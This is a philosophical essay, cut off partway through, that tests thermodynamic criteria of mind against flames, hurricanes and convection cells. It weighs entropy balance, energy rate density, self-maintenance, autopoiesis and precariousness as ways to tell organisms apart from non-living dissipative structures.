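# Flames, hurricanes and other dissipative structures as test cases for thermodynamic criteria of mind

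## The argument from energy flow to life and mind

A dissipative structure is an ordered pattern that exists only while energy or matter flows through it and degrades on the way. The chemist Ilya Prigogine coined the term and won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry largely for his theory of such structures. Candle flames and hurricanes are dissipative structures, and so are living organisms, which decay soon after they stop eating and breathing.

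Several theories of mind build on this fact about organisms. They link mind to life, and life to a flow of energy that keeps a body away from thermodynamic equilibrium, the uniform, inactive state that matter reaches when nothing drives it. This suggests a thermodynamic criterion of mind, by which a system is a candidate if a flow of energy keeps it far from equilibrium. Flames and hurricanes meet this criterion, but almost nobody thinks they have minds. A theory that links mind to energy flow must therefore specify a further feature that organisms have and hurricanes lack. People can then ask whether a computer or a robot has that feature too.

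### The argument in four steps

1. An organism stays ordered by taking in energy in a usable form and passing entropy, a measure of disorder, to its surroundings.
2. This marks living matter off from the rest: it holds off the decay to equilibrium.
3. Mind grows out of life. The organising principles of mind are those of life, or an enriched form of them.
4. So a system that a flow of energy maintains far from equilibrium is a candidate for mind.

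The argument's claims about energy and life come from physicists and chemists, and its claim about life and mind comes from philosophers and theoretical biologists. Few writers accept all of these claims in versions strong enough to support the conclusion.

The argument's first problem is its claim that disequilibrium marks life. A candle flame takes in wax vapour and oxygen, gives off heat and exhaust gases, and keeps its shape for hours while its matter is constantly replaced. A hurricane draws heat from a warm sea, sheds it high in the atmosphere, and remains recognisable for days. An organism's energy budget fits the same description. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, grants that living systems are dissipative structures but denies that this defines life, since candle flames and vortices are also dissipative structures and are plainly inert.

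### Schrödinger's question and the entropy balance

The best-known statement of the thermodynamic view of life is in the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's *What is Life?* (1944). Schrödinger wrote that we call a piece of matter alive when it goes on "doing something" for much longer than we would expect of inanimate matter in similar circumstances. When an inanimate system is left alone in uniform surroundings, friction stops its motion, differences in electric and chemical potential even out, and its temperature becomes uniform. It reaches equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy, in which nothing observable happens.

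A system is not alive just because it takes a long time to reach equilibrium. Schrödinger described a glass of pure water and a glass of sugared water in a sealed case. Nothing seems to happen for a day or so, but the pure water gradually evaporates and condenses on the sugar solution until the first glass is empty. The contents of the case are out of equilibrium all that time, but they are only moving toward it.

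An organism avoids the same end by eating, drinking and breathing, but Schrödinger wanted to know what it gains from them. Exchanging atoms or calories would not explain it, because an adult body holds roughly constant amounts of matter and energy, and one nitrogen atom is as good as another. He answered that every process in the body generates entropy and that the body survives by getting rid of it, which he described as feeding on "negative entropy".

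Entropy can be measured exactly. When a body absorbs heat in small reversible steps, its entropy rises by the sum of each portion of heat divided by the absolute temperature at which it enters. The statistical definition is S = k log D, where k is Boltzmann's constant and D measures the disorder among the body's atoms and molecules.

Modern thermodynamics turns Schrödinger's idea into a balance. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, write it as

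dS = d_iS + d_eS.

The left side, dS, is the change in a system's entropy over a short time. d_iS is the entropy produced inside the system by irreversible processes such as friction, heat conduction and chemical reactions. By the second law of thermodynamics, it is never negative. d_eS is the entropy that crosses the boundary with energy and matter, and it can have either sign. In an isolated system d_eS is zero, so entropy rises until equilibrium. In a steady state dS is zero, so d_eS = −d_iS, which means the system exports exactly as much entropy as it produces.

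Suppose the lower surface of a layer of liquid is at 310 kelvin and its upper surface is at 300. Each joule of heat that flows through the layer brings in 1/310 of a joule per kelvin of entropy at the bottom and carries out 1/300 at the top. The layer therefore exports about 0.0001 joules per kelvin more entropy than it receives, and the processes inside it produce the difference. The calculation would be the same for a slab of tissue with the same surface temperatures.

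Physicists often describe this in terms of free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given temperature. At constant temperature T and volume, it is F = U − TS, where U is the internal energy. Under those conditions, a closed system moves toward the lowest F it can reach. If it does no work, its free energy falls by T d_iS, so dissipating free energy and producing entropy are the same process. Physical free energy differs from variational free energy, the statistical measure in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which *Information and Self-Organization II* (Haken and Portugali, 2021) connects with Bayesian inference.

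In a later note to his chapter, Schrödinger wrote that he would have used free energy himself if his readers had all been physicists. In the same note he conceded the physicist F. Simon's point that the energy content of food matters after all, because an organism has to replace the heat it gives off, and giving off heat is how it disposes of its surplus entropy. His example was a lump of burning coal, which disposes of entropy in the same way. The reaction between coal and oxygen would raise their entropy considerably, but the heat that leaves carries the increase away, so the system ends with roughly the entropy it had before.

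His phrase about lasting longer than inanimate matter does not solve the problem, because to apply it we must already know how long inanimate matter can keep going. A flame can burn for as long as it has fuel and oxygen.

### Convection cells

Schrödinger explained how an organism maintains its order, but not how order could arise from disordered matter, a question Prigogine's work addressed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Order from Disorder Led to Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (1977), the announcement of Prigogine's award, contrasts equilibrium structures such as crystals, which can exist in isolation, with dissipative structures, which exist only together with their surroundings. Dissipative order tends to break down close to equilibrium, but far from equilibrium it can persist and new structures can form.

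The standard example is a shallow layer of liquid heated from below. While the temperature difference between bottom and top is small, the liquid stays still and heat passes upward by conduction. Small disturbances constantly arise when a little liquid becomes slightly warmer, and so less dense, than the liquid around it and starts to rise. But viscosity slows it, it loses its extra heat to the surrounding liquid, and the disturbance dies out.

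Past a certain temperature difference, the liquid rises faster than it can lose its heat. More hot liquid follows it from below, and cooler liquid sinks to replace that. The disturbance grows instead of fading, and the motion spreads until regular hexagonal cells fill the layer. The direction in which each cell turns is a matter of chance. Clockwise and counterclockwise flow are equally stable, as Kondepudi and colleagues explain, and microscopic differences in velocity as the cell forms determine the direction, though a slight flaw in the plates that hold the liquid can favor one direction.

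Dissipative structures also recover from damage. If something disturbs the pattern of cells while the heating continues, the processes that formed the pattern restore it. If the heating stops, the temperatures even out, friction brings the liquid to rest, and the cells disappear.

Convection carries heat faster than conduction does, so it produces entropy at a higher rate. Some theorists generalise this pattern into a principle of maximum entropy production, which *Dissipation + Utilization = Self-Organization* (2023) describes as still controversial.

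Prigogine's theory supports the argument from energy to mind by removing the need for a special vital force, since matter under the right conditions makes and restores its own order. But it also weakens the argument, because this happens even in a heated pan of oil. The convection cells that form there arise spontaneously, depend on their energy supply and repair themselves, which are three of the features that made organisms look special in thermodynamic terms.

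The theory does give the word "maintains" a definite meaning, which is that the flow of energy drives the processes that hold a structure together. A steam engine needs a flow of energy to run, but it keeps its structure when cold. Kondepudi and colleagues distinguish machines from dissipative structures by their entropy production, which measures waste in a machine but comes from the processes that hold a dissipative structure together. A system can therefore have a large energy throughput, meaning that much energy enters and leaves it per unit of time, without needing that energy to keep its structure.

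### What the hurricane refutes

The argument can be read in two ways, and hurricanes count against only the second. Let D stand for maintained disequilibrium, L for life and M for mind. The first reading gives necessary conditions. Whatever has a mind is alive (M → L), and whatever is alive maintains itself in disequilibrium (L → D), so nothing has a mind without maintained disequilibrium (M → D). The second reading gives sufficient conditions. Maintained disequilibrium is enough for life (D → L), and life is enough for mind (L → M), so maintained disequilibrium is enough for mind (D → M).

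A mindless hurricane is a case of D without M, so it refutes D → M but has no bearing on M → D. Similarly, a wheelbarrow refutes the claim that everything with a wheel is a car, but it casts no doubt on whether cars have wheels.

The word "candidate" in the thermodynamic criterion falls somewhere between these readings. Calling a driven system a candidate means only that it is worth asking whether the system has a mind. But if disequilibrium alone is enough to make a system a candidate, the hurricane and the pan of oil are candidates too. Under a looser notion of disequilibrium, so is an electrical resistor, which at voltage V, current I and temperature T produces entropy at the rate VI/T without forming any pattern. The criterion would then rule out little besides systems near equilibrium, such as a crystal in a drawer.

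Objections to the necessary reading have to come from other cases, such as the spores and frozen sperm Rennard mentions, which make difficulties for several definitions of life. A frozen cell has no running metabolism, but it is not dead in the ordinary sense, because it can resume its activity. If it counts as alive, then L → D is false as it stands and needs a qualification about what the cell does when active. This matters little for the theory of mind, since nobody supposes that a frozen sperm cell perceives or thinks.

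More depends on M → L. Functionalists hold that a mind, like a means of transport, can be physically realised in many ways, and that what matters is how the system works. Someone who accepts this for minds but not for life could expect a mind in something that never lived, and would then need a separate reason to think that minds require maintained disequilibrium.

### Who defends which step

Hardly anyone disputes that organisms persist by exporting entropy. The claim that exporting entropy makes them alive has much weaker support, even among people who put thermodynamics at the centre of biology. Kondepudi and colleagues call organisms "undoubtedly" dissipative structures and hold that thermodynamics, not mechanics, is the foundational science of organisms. Yet they treat living systems as a subset of dissipative structures, and they state that the driven systems they have built in their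 laboratory are not alive, although these behave in some ways like organisms.

Rod Swenson, who works at the same University of Connecticut centre for the study of perception and action as De Bari and Dixon, goes further. In *A grand unified theory for the unification of physics* (2023), Swenson rejects the view that physical systems tend toward disorder while life and mind tend toward order, and proposes that a law of maximum entropy production governs them all. He had earlier applied the idea to perception and action with the psychologist Michael Turvey. They reasoned that ordered flow produces entropy faster than disordered flow, and that an animal that can perceive and move can reach stores of energy that would otherwise be inaccessible. On this view, physics favours the appearance of perceiving creatures on a planet like the Earth. That would explain why minds exist in a driven world,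 but it would not imply that every driven system has one.

The claim that mind grows out of life has its strongest defenders in a different tradition, which draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas and the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Maturana wrote in 1970 that living systems are cognitive systems, with or without a nervous system. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, a tribute to Varela by a philosopher who had worked with him, spells the thought out in five moves:

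- Life is autopoiesis, or self-production: a network of molecular reactions that regenerates itself and the boundary around it.
- A system of this sort is an individual, a self in a minimal sense.
- An individual has a world, the range of things it can interact with.
- Within that world some things are good for it and others bad, so that it makes sense of its surroundings. Sugar is food only for something with a metabolism that can use it.
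- Sense-making amounts to cognition, in the minimal sense of perceiving and acting in ways that keep the organism viable.

None of these steps mentions entropy. Energy enters the account indirectly, because a self-producing system must constantly rebuild itself and so must stay open to a flow of matter, which Thompson identifies as metabolism. Autopoiesis therefore implies disequilibrium, but nothing in the account implies that a system in disequilibrium is autopoietic. The best-developed case for continuity between life and mind thus supports the claim that energy flow is necessary for life and mind, but not the claim that it is sufficient.

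Jonas excluded storms on different grounds. He compared an organism with a wave and said that the wave, unlike the organism, has no reality beyond the smaller events that compose it. Thompson disagreed in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, published seven years after his tribute to Varela. Drawing on the philosophers Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Gilbert Simondon, he accepted that waves, soap bubbles and convection rolls are real wholes whose parts determine one another. The behaviour of a convection cell suggests that he is right. If so, a hurricane is also more than a collection of moving air, and it must differ from an organism in the kind of whole it is.

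### Life, cognition, agency and consciousness

Much of the dispute about flames and storms depends on which of four properties is being discussed. Life concerns how a system is organised and keeps going. Cognition concerns perceiving surroundings, or responding to them, in ways that affect what the system does. Agency also requires that the system itself adjust how it interacts with those surroundings. Consciousness is felt experience. A system might have one of these properties and lack another, so showing that it is alive does not show that it has experiences.

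Whether life already includes cognition depends partly on how strictly "cognition" is defined. The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that the slogan "living is cognition" confuses cognition with adaptation, and she wanted a stricter use of the term. Thompson replied that adaptation is a background condition that every surviving organism meets, while sense-making is the activity that maintains that condition. He later conceded part of the point in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, where he wrote that a single-celled organism makes sense of its world but is not cognitive if cognition means being directed toward objects as things with more to them than is present at the moment, a definition close to Boden's.

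The same essay offers a usable test for agency. An organism and its environment act on each other, and in purely physical terms neither has priority, but the organism can change this interaction to suit its own needs, as a bird does when it adjusts its wings to ride the wind. A soap bubble or a wave does not do this, which is why, in Thompson's view, neither makes sense of its environment.

Even those who hold that life and mind are continuous disagree about consciousness. Jonas asked where among living things inwardness begins, and saw no better place than the beginning of life. The biologist Lynn Margulis wrote of conscious cells. Thompson disagreed, for reasons that seem strong. Being conscious of something appears to require being able to form intentions about it, and a cell shows no sign of such access to its own sense-making. A first-person point of view probably needs a nervous system.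 Many processes that regulate life in our own bodies are also unconscious, and it is hard to describe them that way if every cell is conscious. So a defender of the strongest link between life and mind can hold that a bacterium has a rudimentary mind but no experience.

### Further conditions or a continuum

A defender of the link between energy and mind can respond to the examples of flames and hurricanes in two ways. They can add conditions that organisms meet and storms do not, or they can accept that storms are at the low end of a scale on which organisms are higher up.

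Three added conditions recur in the literature. *Precariousness* means that a system's processes would run down without the organisation they jointly sustain. Thompson, who takes the notion from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, gives the example of a broken cell, whose contents diffuse into a molecular soup.

A system is *self-producing*, or autopoietic, if its processes make the components that carry them out and also set the system apart from its surroundings. Rennard thinks convection cells meet this condition, which would make it useless here, but he reads it loosely. A convection cell organises the movement of liquid that was already there. It doesn't make the liquid or build a membrane around it.

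*Adaptivity*, also Di Paolo's term, means that a system registers that it is nearing the limits within which it can exist and changes its activity to stay inside them. Thompson adds it because self-production alone is too weak a criterion. Chemists have made vesicles that produce and repair their own membranes but have no metabolism and no flexible way of dealing with their environment.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, add a condition about how processes combine. They observe that a single self-organising process tends to bring itself to a stop, and propose linking two such processes so that the waste of one is an ingredient the other needs. Each then supplies and limits the conditions under which the other runs, and the pair tends toward a state in which both continue. On their account, purpose begins with how the processes are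 arranged rather than how much energy they consume.

Readers may suspect that any such condition was added to exclude an awkward case. Rennard makes this complaint about the proposal that living systems must also contain a description of themselves, which he finds useful but ad hoc. A condition is justified if there is reason to expect it to matter to minds, regardless of whether it excludes hurricanes. Adaptivity plausibly meets this standard, because an adaptive system can do well or badly and itself responds to the difference.

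Those who prefer a continuum can avoid the charge. Kondepudi and colleagues expect dissipative structures to range from non-living to living with no sharp break. The history of life gives this view some support, since in most accounts life emerged gradually from simpler chemistry. Rennard objects that dissipative structures appear abruptly, as convection does at its threshold, and so fit badly with a gradual origin. This objection is fairly weak, because a structure can appear suddenly and still differ from others only by degree.

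However, a continuum needs a property that varies along it. Unless its defenders can name one that a hurricane has a little of and a bacterium has more of, placing them on one scale adds nothing to the statement that both dissipate energy. Energy throughput is the easiest property to measure, but a candle flame has a good deal of it.

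## The candle flame and the amount of energy a system uses

A candle flame is a small body of hot gas in which wax vapour burns. A match supplies the first heat, and the flame then supplies its own. This heat melts the top of the candle into a shallow pool. The liquid wax climbs the wick because it clings to the fibres. Near the top, it gets hot enough to vaporise, and the vapour burns where it meets oxygen from the air.

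The burning also makes the gas expand and rise. The rising gas carries away the carbon dioxide and water vapour that would otherwise smother the flame, and fresh air flows in at the base. The flame stays hot enough to ignite the wax vapour that arrives next. Heat from the burning therefore maintains the supply of fuel and air that the burning depends on.

### Power per kilogram

The simplest way to turn the thermodynamic criterion into a scale is to measure energy throughput. But if more energy per second meant more mind, the Sun, which gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, would far surpass every animal. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who wants a measure of complexity rather than of mind, avoids a similar result by dividing a system's power by its mass. Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, calls this energy rate density:

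Φ = P/m,

where P is the energy that passes through the system each second, in watts, and m is its mass in kilograms. He prefers it to entropy production and information content, which Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, criticises as hard to define and even harder to measure.

The Sun has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so its energy rate density is only 0.0002 watts per kilogram. An adult who weighs 65 kilograms and eats 2,800 kilocalories a day runs on about 136 watts, or 2 watts per kilogram. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, or 14 watts per kilogram. Chaisson's own figures are close to this. *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* gives about 20 watts per kilogram for grey matter. *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* (Solis, 2023), a physician's critique of the measure, cites 15 watts per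 kilogram for the brain from Chaisson's 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*.

As a rough estimate, a candle that burns 6 grams of wax an hour, with each gram releasing 43 kilojoules, gives off about 70 watts. If the flame fills one cubic centimetre at about 1,400 kelvin, the gas in it weighs about a quarter of a milligram. If we count a 70-gram candle as part of the system, the power is the same but the mass is far greater.

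| System | Power (watts) | Mass (kilograms) | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.0002 |
| Human body | 136 | 65 | 2 |
| Human brain | 20 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Candle and flame (estimate) | 70 | 0.07 | 1,000 |
| Gas in the flame alone (estimate) | 70 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 280 million |

The brain ranks last in total power. In power per unit mass, it ranks above the Sun and the body as a whole, but far below the candle flame. The estimate of power per unit mass for the gas in the flame would have to be too high by a factor of 20 million for the brain to rank above it.

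Measuring entropy production instead of energy use does not help, because the candle still ranks above the brain. A system that turns its energy into heat in a room at 300 kelvin produces entropy at a rate of roughly P/300, where P is its power in watts. That is about 0.23 watts per kelvin for the candle and 0.07 for the brain.

The candle's score also depends on where we draw its boundary. If we include the wax, the candle's power per kilogram doubles by the time it has burned down to half its original mass, even if the flame has not changed. Solis raises the same difficulty about coral reefs and cities, which have no obvious boundary.

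Energy rate density also gives odd results for living things. In the figures Solis collects from *Cosmic Evolution*, the bacterium *E. coli* uses about 100 watts per kilogram and a common soil bacterium about 1,000, while a person riding a bicycle uses about 10. A Pentium II chip from 1999 uses about 10 million, so the power that AI chips draw is poor evidence of a mind.

Some stars have a higher rate of energy flow per kilogram than plants. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, calculates that the Sun will reach about 0.2 watts per kilogram near the end of its life, some seven billion years from now, compared with his average of 0.09 for plants.

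Energy use does not track thought within a single brain either. According to the estimates Solis cites, mental tasks account for at most about 5 percent of the brain's energy use. Most of the rest goes to maintaining the brain's structure and the electrical gradients across its cells. Running, by contrast, can raise the whole body's rate of energy use almost tenfold.

Chaisson writes that dividing a system's energy use by its mass allows comparison among "virtually every kind of system encountered in Nature", which would include flames. He anticipated awkward cases. He presents his values as typical of broad categories, and *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* argues that exceptions are inevitable and that the upward trend over 14 billion years matters more than any single value. He also thinks each kind of system has an optimal range, since too little energy starves it and too much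 destroys it.

This reply may be enough to defend a claim about long-run trends in complexity, but it cannot defend a criterion of mind, which has to sort individual cases correctly. Chaisson does not use the measure as a criterion of mind. In a passage that Solis quotes from *Cosmic Evolution*, he accepts that the computer chip is more complex than a human brain but denies that this makes such machines "more sentient".

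Energy rate density has weak support even as a measure of complexity. Solis objects that Chaisson never checks it against an independent measure. Chaisson also argues for dividing by mass from the premise that any living thing is more complicated than any inanimate one, so the high scores of living things are not independent evidence for the measure.

### Self-maintenance and changing what one does

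A better criterion might look at what the energy does inside a system. The psychologist Mark Bickhard has developed one, and his standard example is the candle flame. *Normativity* (Allen and Bickhard, 2011) begins by contrasting equilibrium structures with dissipative ones, which need a flow of energy. Some dissipative structures, such as a vat of reacting chemicals, rely entirely on outside sources to keep them going. A candle flame helps keep itself going by melting wax, drawing in air and keeping itself hot. Allen and Bickhard call such a system *self-maintenant*.

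The flame's contribution to maintaining itself is limited, however, because it can only burn. A bacterium can maintain itself by doing different things in different conditions. It keeps swimming if it is heading toward more sugar, but if it is heading toward less, it tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new direction. Allen and Bickhard call the bacterium *recursively self-maintenant* because it maintains its ability to maintain itself as conditions change.

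Allen and Bickhard find the beginnings of norms in the sequence from flame to bacterium to frog. Because a flame has to be maintained to exist, they say that whatever helps maintain it has a function, and that the flame has "a normative stake in its own existence", though they do not think it is an agent. A bacterium's activity can also be appropriate or inappropriate to its circumstances. A frog may be able to flick its tongue at a fly or a worm, or jump into the water to escape a bird. Whichever it does, it takes for granted that its surroundings are suitable, and it can be wrong. Allen and Bickhard think representation and truth start with this possibility of error.

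The claim about the flame is the weakest part of this account. Melting wax helps the flame continue, but it also helps use up the candle, and the physics of burning gives no reason to call one outcome rather than the other the purpose of the melting. At most, a flame is *norm-establishing*, meaning that its conditions of existence make some states better or worse for it. It is not *norm-following*, because those conditions do not guide its behaviour.

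Bickhard could reply that norms have to start somewhere in nature, and that a process which helps sustain itself is a reasonable place. But if norms arise this easily, having them is weak evidence of mind, and Bickhard's account depends mostly on the bacterium's ability to switch between activities.

### Where a flame's stability ends

A steady flame can look as though it is regulating its temperature. What happens is simpler. Let Q_in be the heat that burning supplies to the flame each second and Q_out the heat that the flame loses. The temperature T is steady when

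Q_in = Q_out.

In a healthy flame, the rate of burning depends mainly on how quickly wax vapour and oxygen meet, so Q_in changes little with temperature. Q_out rises with temperature, because hot things lose heat faster. If the flame cools slightly, it loses less heat than it gains and warms up again. If it gets slightly too hot, it loses more than it gains and cools. The steady state is stable as long as Q_out rises more steeply with temperature than Q_in does:

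dQ_out/dT > dQ_in/dT.

A candle flame goes out if it gets too cool. The reactions slow down so sharply that the heat supply falls faster than the heat loss, so each drop in temperature leads to another. This decline can start when a strong draught carries heat away and scatters the vapour, or when a shortage of oxygen slows the burning. Allen and Bickhard describe the range of conditions that a flame can survive as "fairly narrow".

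The flame returns to its usual temperature the way a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. An electric iron without a thermostat also settles at a steady temperature once it loses heat as fast as the current supplies it. Neither the iron nor the flame detects a change and responds to it. To regulate itself, a flame would need a further process that detected the cooling and, say, increased the supply of fuel. Cells have such processes, but a flame near its limit keeps burning in the same way, only more weakly, until it goes out.

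The wick of a modern candle is a slightly harder case. Manufacturers braid it so that its tip curls into the hot edge of the flame and burns off, which stops the exposed part from growing too long. This corrects a deviation, but the manufacturer designed it to happen, and the wick curls the same way whether or not the flame is in danger of going out.

### Whether a flame produces itself

To be self-producing, a system must make its own working components and boundary as well as maintain itself. A flame can meet this requirement without making its wax or oxygen, just as an animal can without making all its food. But the flame must make the things that do the burning, and whether it does depends on the fuel.

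Liu (2020), in *On the definition of a self-sustaining chemical reaction system*, proposes a test that uses a stirred tank. Raw materials flow in at a constant rate, and the mixture flows out equally fast. A set of reactions is self-sustaining if it meets two conditions:

- If the tank starts with suitable molecules in it, what flows out continues to differ from what flows in, so the reactions are still going.
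- If the tank starts with nothing but solvent, what flows out ends up identical to what flows in, so the reactions never get started.

A self-sustaining system therefore needs a seed, and once it has one it replaces the reactive molecules that the outflow washes away.

Hydrogen passes this test in the early stages of burning. Three of the main reactions are:

H + O₂ → O + OH

O + H₂ → H + OH

OH + H₂ → H + H₂O

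Hydrogen gas and oxygen gas can sit mixed together without reacting. But suppose a spark makes a single hydrogen atom, H. The first reaction uses it up and makes an oxygen atom and an OH. The oxygen atom then yields one new hydrogen atom and another OH, and the two OHs yield a hydrogen atom each. The total is

H + O₂ + 3H₂ → 3H + 2H₂O,

so one hydrogen atom has become three, and each of them can start the sequence again. H, O and OH carry out the burning, and the burning makes more of them.

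Liu's example of a fire that fails the test is burning carbon. Carbon combines with oxygen to form carbon monoxide or carbon dioxide, and the monoxide can combine with more oxygen to form the dioxide. Only this last reaction needs the product of another reaction, and carbon and oxygen can start burning without it. If carbon and oxygen flow in and the temperature is high enough, burning begins without a molecular seed, whatever the tank contained at first.

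Liu therefore puts hydrogen fires in the same category as life and leaves open how to tell them apart, though nothing as simple as the spark that makes the seed of a hydrogen fire can make the seed of a cell. One of the article's reviewers, the botanist David Baum, called its discussion of fire "pretty shallow". He also objected that the model allows reactions to run in only one direction, whereas most real reactions are reversible.

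The test is also limited when applied to fires because it takes the temperature as given, while fires make their own heat. A bed of glowing charcoal keeps itself hot enough to go on burning, so it is self-maintenant in Bickhard's sense, meaning that it helps to bring about the conditions it needs. It still fails Liu's test, which requires a set of reactions to regenerate its own reactive molecules.

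Liu does not discuss candle wax. Wax consists of hydrocarbons, and H, O and OH also take part in hydrocarbon flames, so a candle flame is probably closer to the hydrogen case than to the carbon one. If so, it meets part of the condition of self-production, because it remakes some of the components that keep it burning. But the flame makes nothing like a cell's membrane. Its visible edge, which is roughly where vapour and oxygen meet and burn, does not control what passes through.

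A candle flame also passes on little when it lights another candle, because the new flame's character depends on its own wax, wick and air. Liu suggests that seed molecules carry a basic form of heredity, since different seeds can start different reactions in the same mixture. Another reviewer, the biologist Wentao Ma, replied that Darwinian evolution needs the unlimited heredity found in living things. A hydrogen atom comes in only one form, so a fire it starts has no inherited variations for selection to act on.

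### Flames and organisms as streams of matter

Still, flames and organisms, unlike machines, are made of the matter that flows through them. Nicholson (2018), in *Reconceptualizing the Organism*, compares organisms to streams, an image he takes from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. A stream keeps its form only because water constantly enters and leaves it. In an engine, fuel passes through a solid frame that takes no part in the chemical reaction. An animal has no such frame, because it constantly rebuilds its body from what it eats.

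The biologist J. B. S. Haldane used a flame to make the same point. Nobody can stop a flame or an animal, examine its parts and start it again, as a mechanic can with an engine. Relighting a candle makes a new flame from the remaining wax. Nicholson thinks a flame represents metabolism better than a whirlpool does, because chemical reactions sustain the flame.

He also considers the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one until none of the originals remained. The ship kept its form while its matter changed, as an organism does, but people had to repair it, and they did so only when needed. An organism continuously replaces its own matter, and it also grows and develops. A candle flame, like an organism, draws in new matter continuously by its own activity, but it does not develop. After an initial flare, it keeps a steady form until something disturbs it or the wax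 runs out.

Nicholson then derives norms from the organism's dependence on activity. Since an organism has to keep working to exist, we can say objectively what is good or bad for it by asking what helps keep it far from equilibrium. He also attributes a minimal kind of agency to organisms, partly because they mark themselves off from their surroundings by exchanging matter and energy with them. A flame also depends on its own activity and exchanges matter, so this reasoning would seem to make it an agent.

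To avoid this, Nicholson would need to rely on differences he lists elsewhere in the chapter. Organisms store energy, have membranes that help control what enters and leaves, and contain parts with distinct functions. Organisms and flames also differ in how they get fuel to react with oxygen, a reaction that needs some energy to start. A flame supplies that energy by being very hot. A cell uses enzymes, proteins that lower the amount needed. Because each enzyme acts on particular reactions, a cell can run many different ones side by side at a temperature it can survive.

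Some philosophers think these differences make flames useless for understanding life. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio argue that non-living dissipative structures are too simple to explain the autonomy of organisms, and cannot be a starting point for explaining it. Nicholson thinks this goes too far, because living systems must have emerged from non-living ones that organised themselves. He is probably right about the history, but that does not settle how much a flame can explain. He also accepts that knowledge of simple dissipative structures is not enough to explain organisms.

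The biggest practical difference between a flame and an organism is stored energy. The wax under a flame is also a store, but the flame did not build it up and cannot save any of it for later. A person can survive for weeks without food, whereas a flame goes out almost as soon as the vapour stops. Nicholson says that organisms have no "off" switch and that even spores maintain a low metabolism, although Rennard's frozen sperm cells seem to be an exception. A flame has no dormant state. It depends on its energy supply more strictly than any animal does, so ranking minds by how strictly they depend on energy works no better than ranking them by how much they use.

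## The hurricane and the condition of precariousness

A candle flame depends on its own heat as well as its fuel. This makes it precarious, meaning that its processes would run down without the organisation they sustain together. A hurricane is a harder test of this condition because its distinct regions do different things, and it can break up while the sea beneath it is still warm.

### A heat engine over warm water

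According to Emanuel's *The Theory of Hurricanes* (1991), about 80 tropical cyclones form each year, and roughly 60 percent of them reach winds of 32 metres per second, the threshold for a hurricane. Their energy comes from the sea. The air just above the water is too dry to be in equilibrium with it, so water evaporates and the vapour carries heat out of the sea. This does not require the water to be much hotter than the air, and in the tropics the difference is usually less than 1°C.

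Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats a mature hurricane as an approximate Carnot engine, the ideal engine that turns heat into work as efficiently as thermodynamics allows. The air goes through four stages:

1. Near the surface, it spirals in toward the low pressure at the storm's centre. It takes up heat and water vapour on the way and stays at about the temperature of the sea.
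2. Between 5 and 100 kilometres from the centre, it turns upward and climbs through the eyewall, a ring of towering cloud around the nearly clear eye. The vapour condenses as it rises.
3. At a height of about 15 kilometres, it flows outward and loses heat to space by radiation, at a much lower temperature than the sea's.
4. Far from the storm, it sinks back toward the surface.

The last stage is partly a device for closing the cycle on paper, since a real storm constantly exchanges air with its surroundings.

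Condensation releases heat in a hurricane's eyewall, but the air took up that heat from the sea. Emanuel compares the common claim that condensation drives hurricanes to saying that falling counterweights drive an elevator.

The efficiency follows from the entropy balance. Suppose the sea is at 300 kelvin and the outflow at 200. If the air takes up 300 joules at the surface, its entropy rises by 300/300 = 1 joule per kelvin. To get rid of that entropy at 200 kelvin, it has to give off only 200 joules. The other 100 are available to drive the wind, so the efficiency is

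ε = (T_s − T_o)/T_s = (300 − 200)/300 = 1/3,

where T_s is the temperature of the sea surface and T_o that of the outflow. This is also Emanuel's figure for typical tropical conditions. Lecture notes from Harvard add that a taller storm is more efficient, because the air at its top is colder.

The wind also helps to fuel the storm. Faster wind speeds up evaporation, which strengthens the storm, which speeds up the wind. A textbook hosted by LibreTexts describes tropical cyclones as creating their own fuel, since their winds raise large waves whose spray evaporates quickly. The heat was already in the sea, but the storm makes it available much faster than calm air would.

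This feedback does not normally run away, because friction grows faster than the heat supply does. As a simplification, let the heat supply be av and the energy lost to friction bv³, where v is the wind speed and a and b are constants. The wind is steady when

εav = bv³, or v = √(εa/b).

If the wind doubles from its steady speed, the energy supply doubles but the losses rise eightfold, so the storm slows down. If the wind slackens, supply exceeds loss and the storm speeds up. A hurricane settles at a steady speed as a flame settles at a steady temperature, with no part that detects and corrects deviations. Emanuel's more detailed equations have no steady solution when the sea is hot enough or the outflow cold enough. In this regime, which he calls the hypercane regime, lower pressure brings in more heat, which lowers the pressure further.

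Most storms never reach the maximum strength that theory allows. Some reduce their own heat supply, because their strong winds stir up cold water from below and cool the sea surface. Others draw dry air into their cores.

When a hurricane passes over land, it loses most of its evaporation while friction continues. A rough calculation shows how quickly the wind would then fall. Air in a layer of depth H loses its energy of motion to drag over a time of about

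t = H/(2Cv),

where C is a drag coefficient, about 0.002 over the sea. For a layer 10,000 metres deep moving at 50 metres per second, t is 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. This treats the air as equally dense at every height, and rough ground slows the wind faster than water does. A hurricane therefore carries a reserve of motion that lasts for hours, where a flame has almost no reserve at all.

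### Individuated and precarious structures

The hurricane's dependence on itself puts it in the same class as organisms. Virgo's (2011) doctoral thesis, *Thermodynamics and the structure of living systems*, argues that organisms are individuated, precarious dissipative structures, and that some non-living systems are too. *Motility at the origin of life* (Froese, Virgo and Ikegami, 2014) defines a dissipative structure as precarious if enough disruption stops it from being maintained, and as individuated if its own processes confine it to a particular place.

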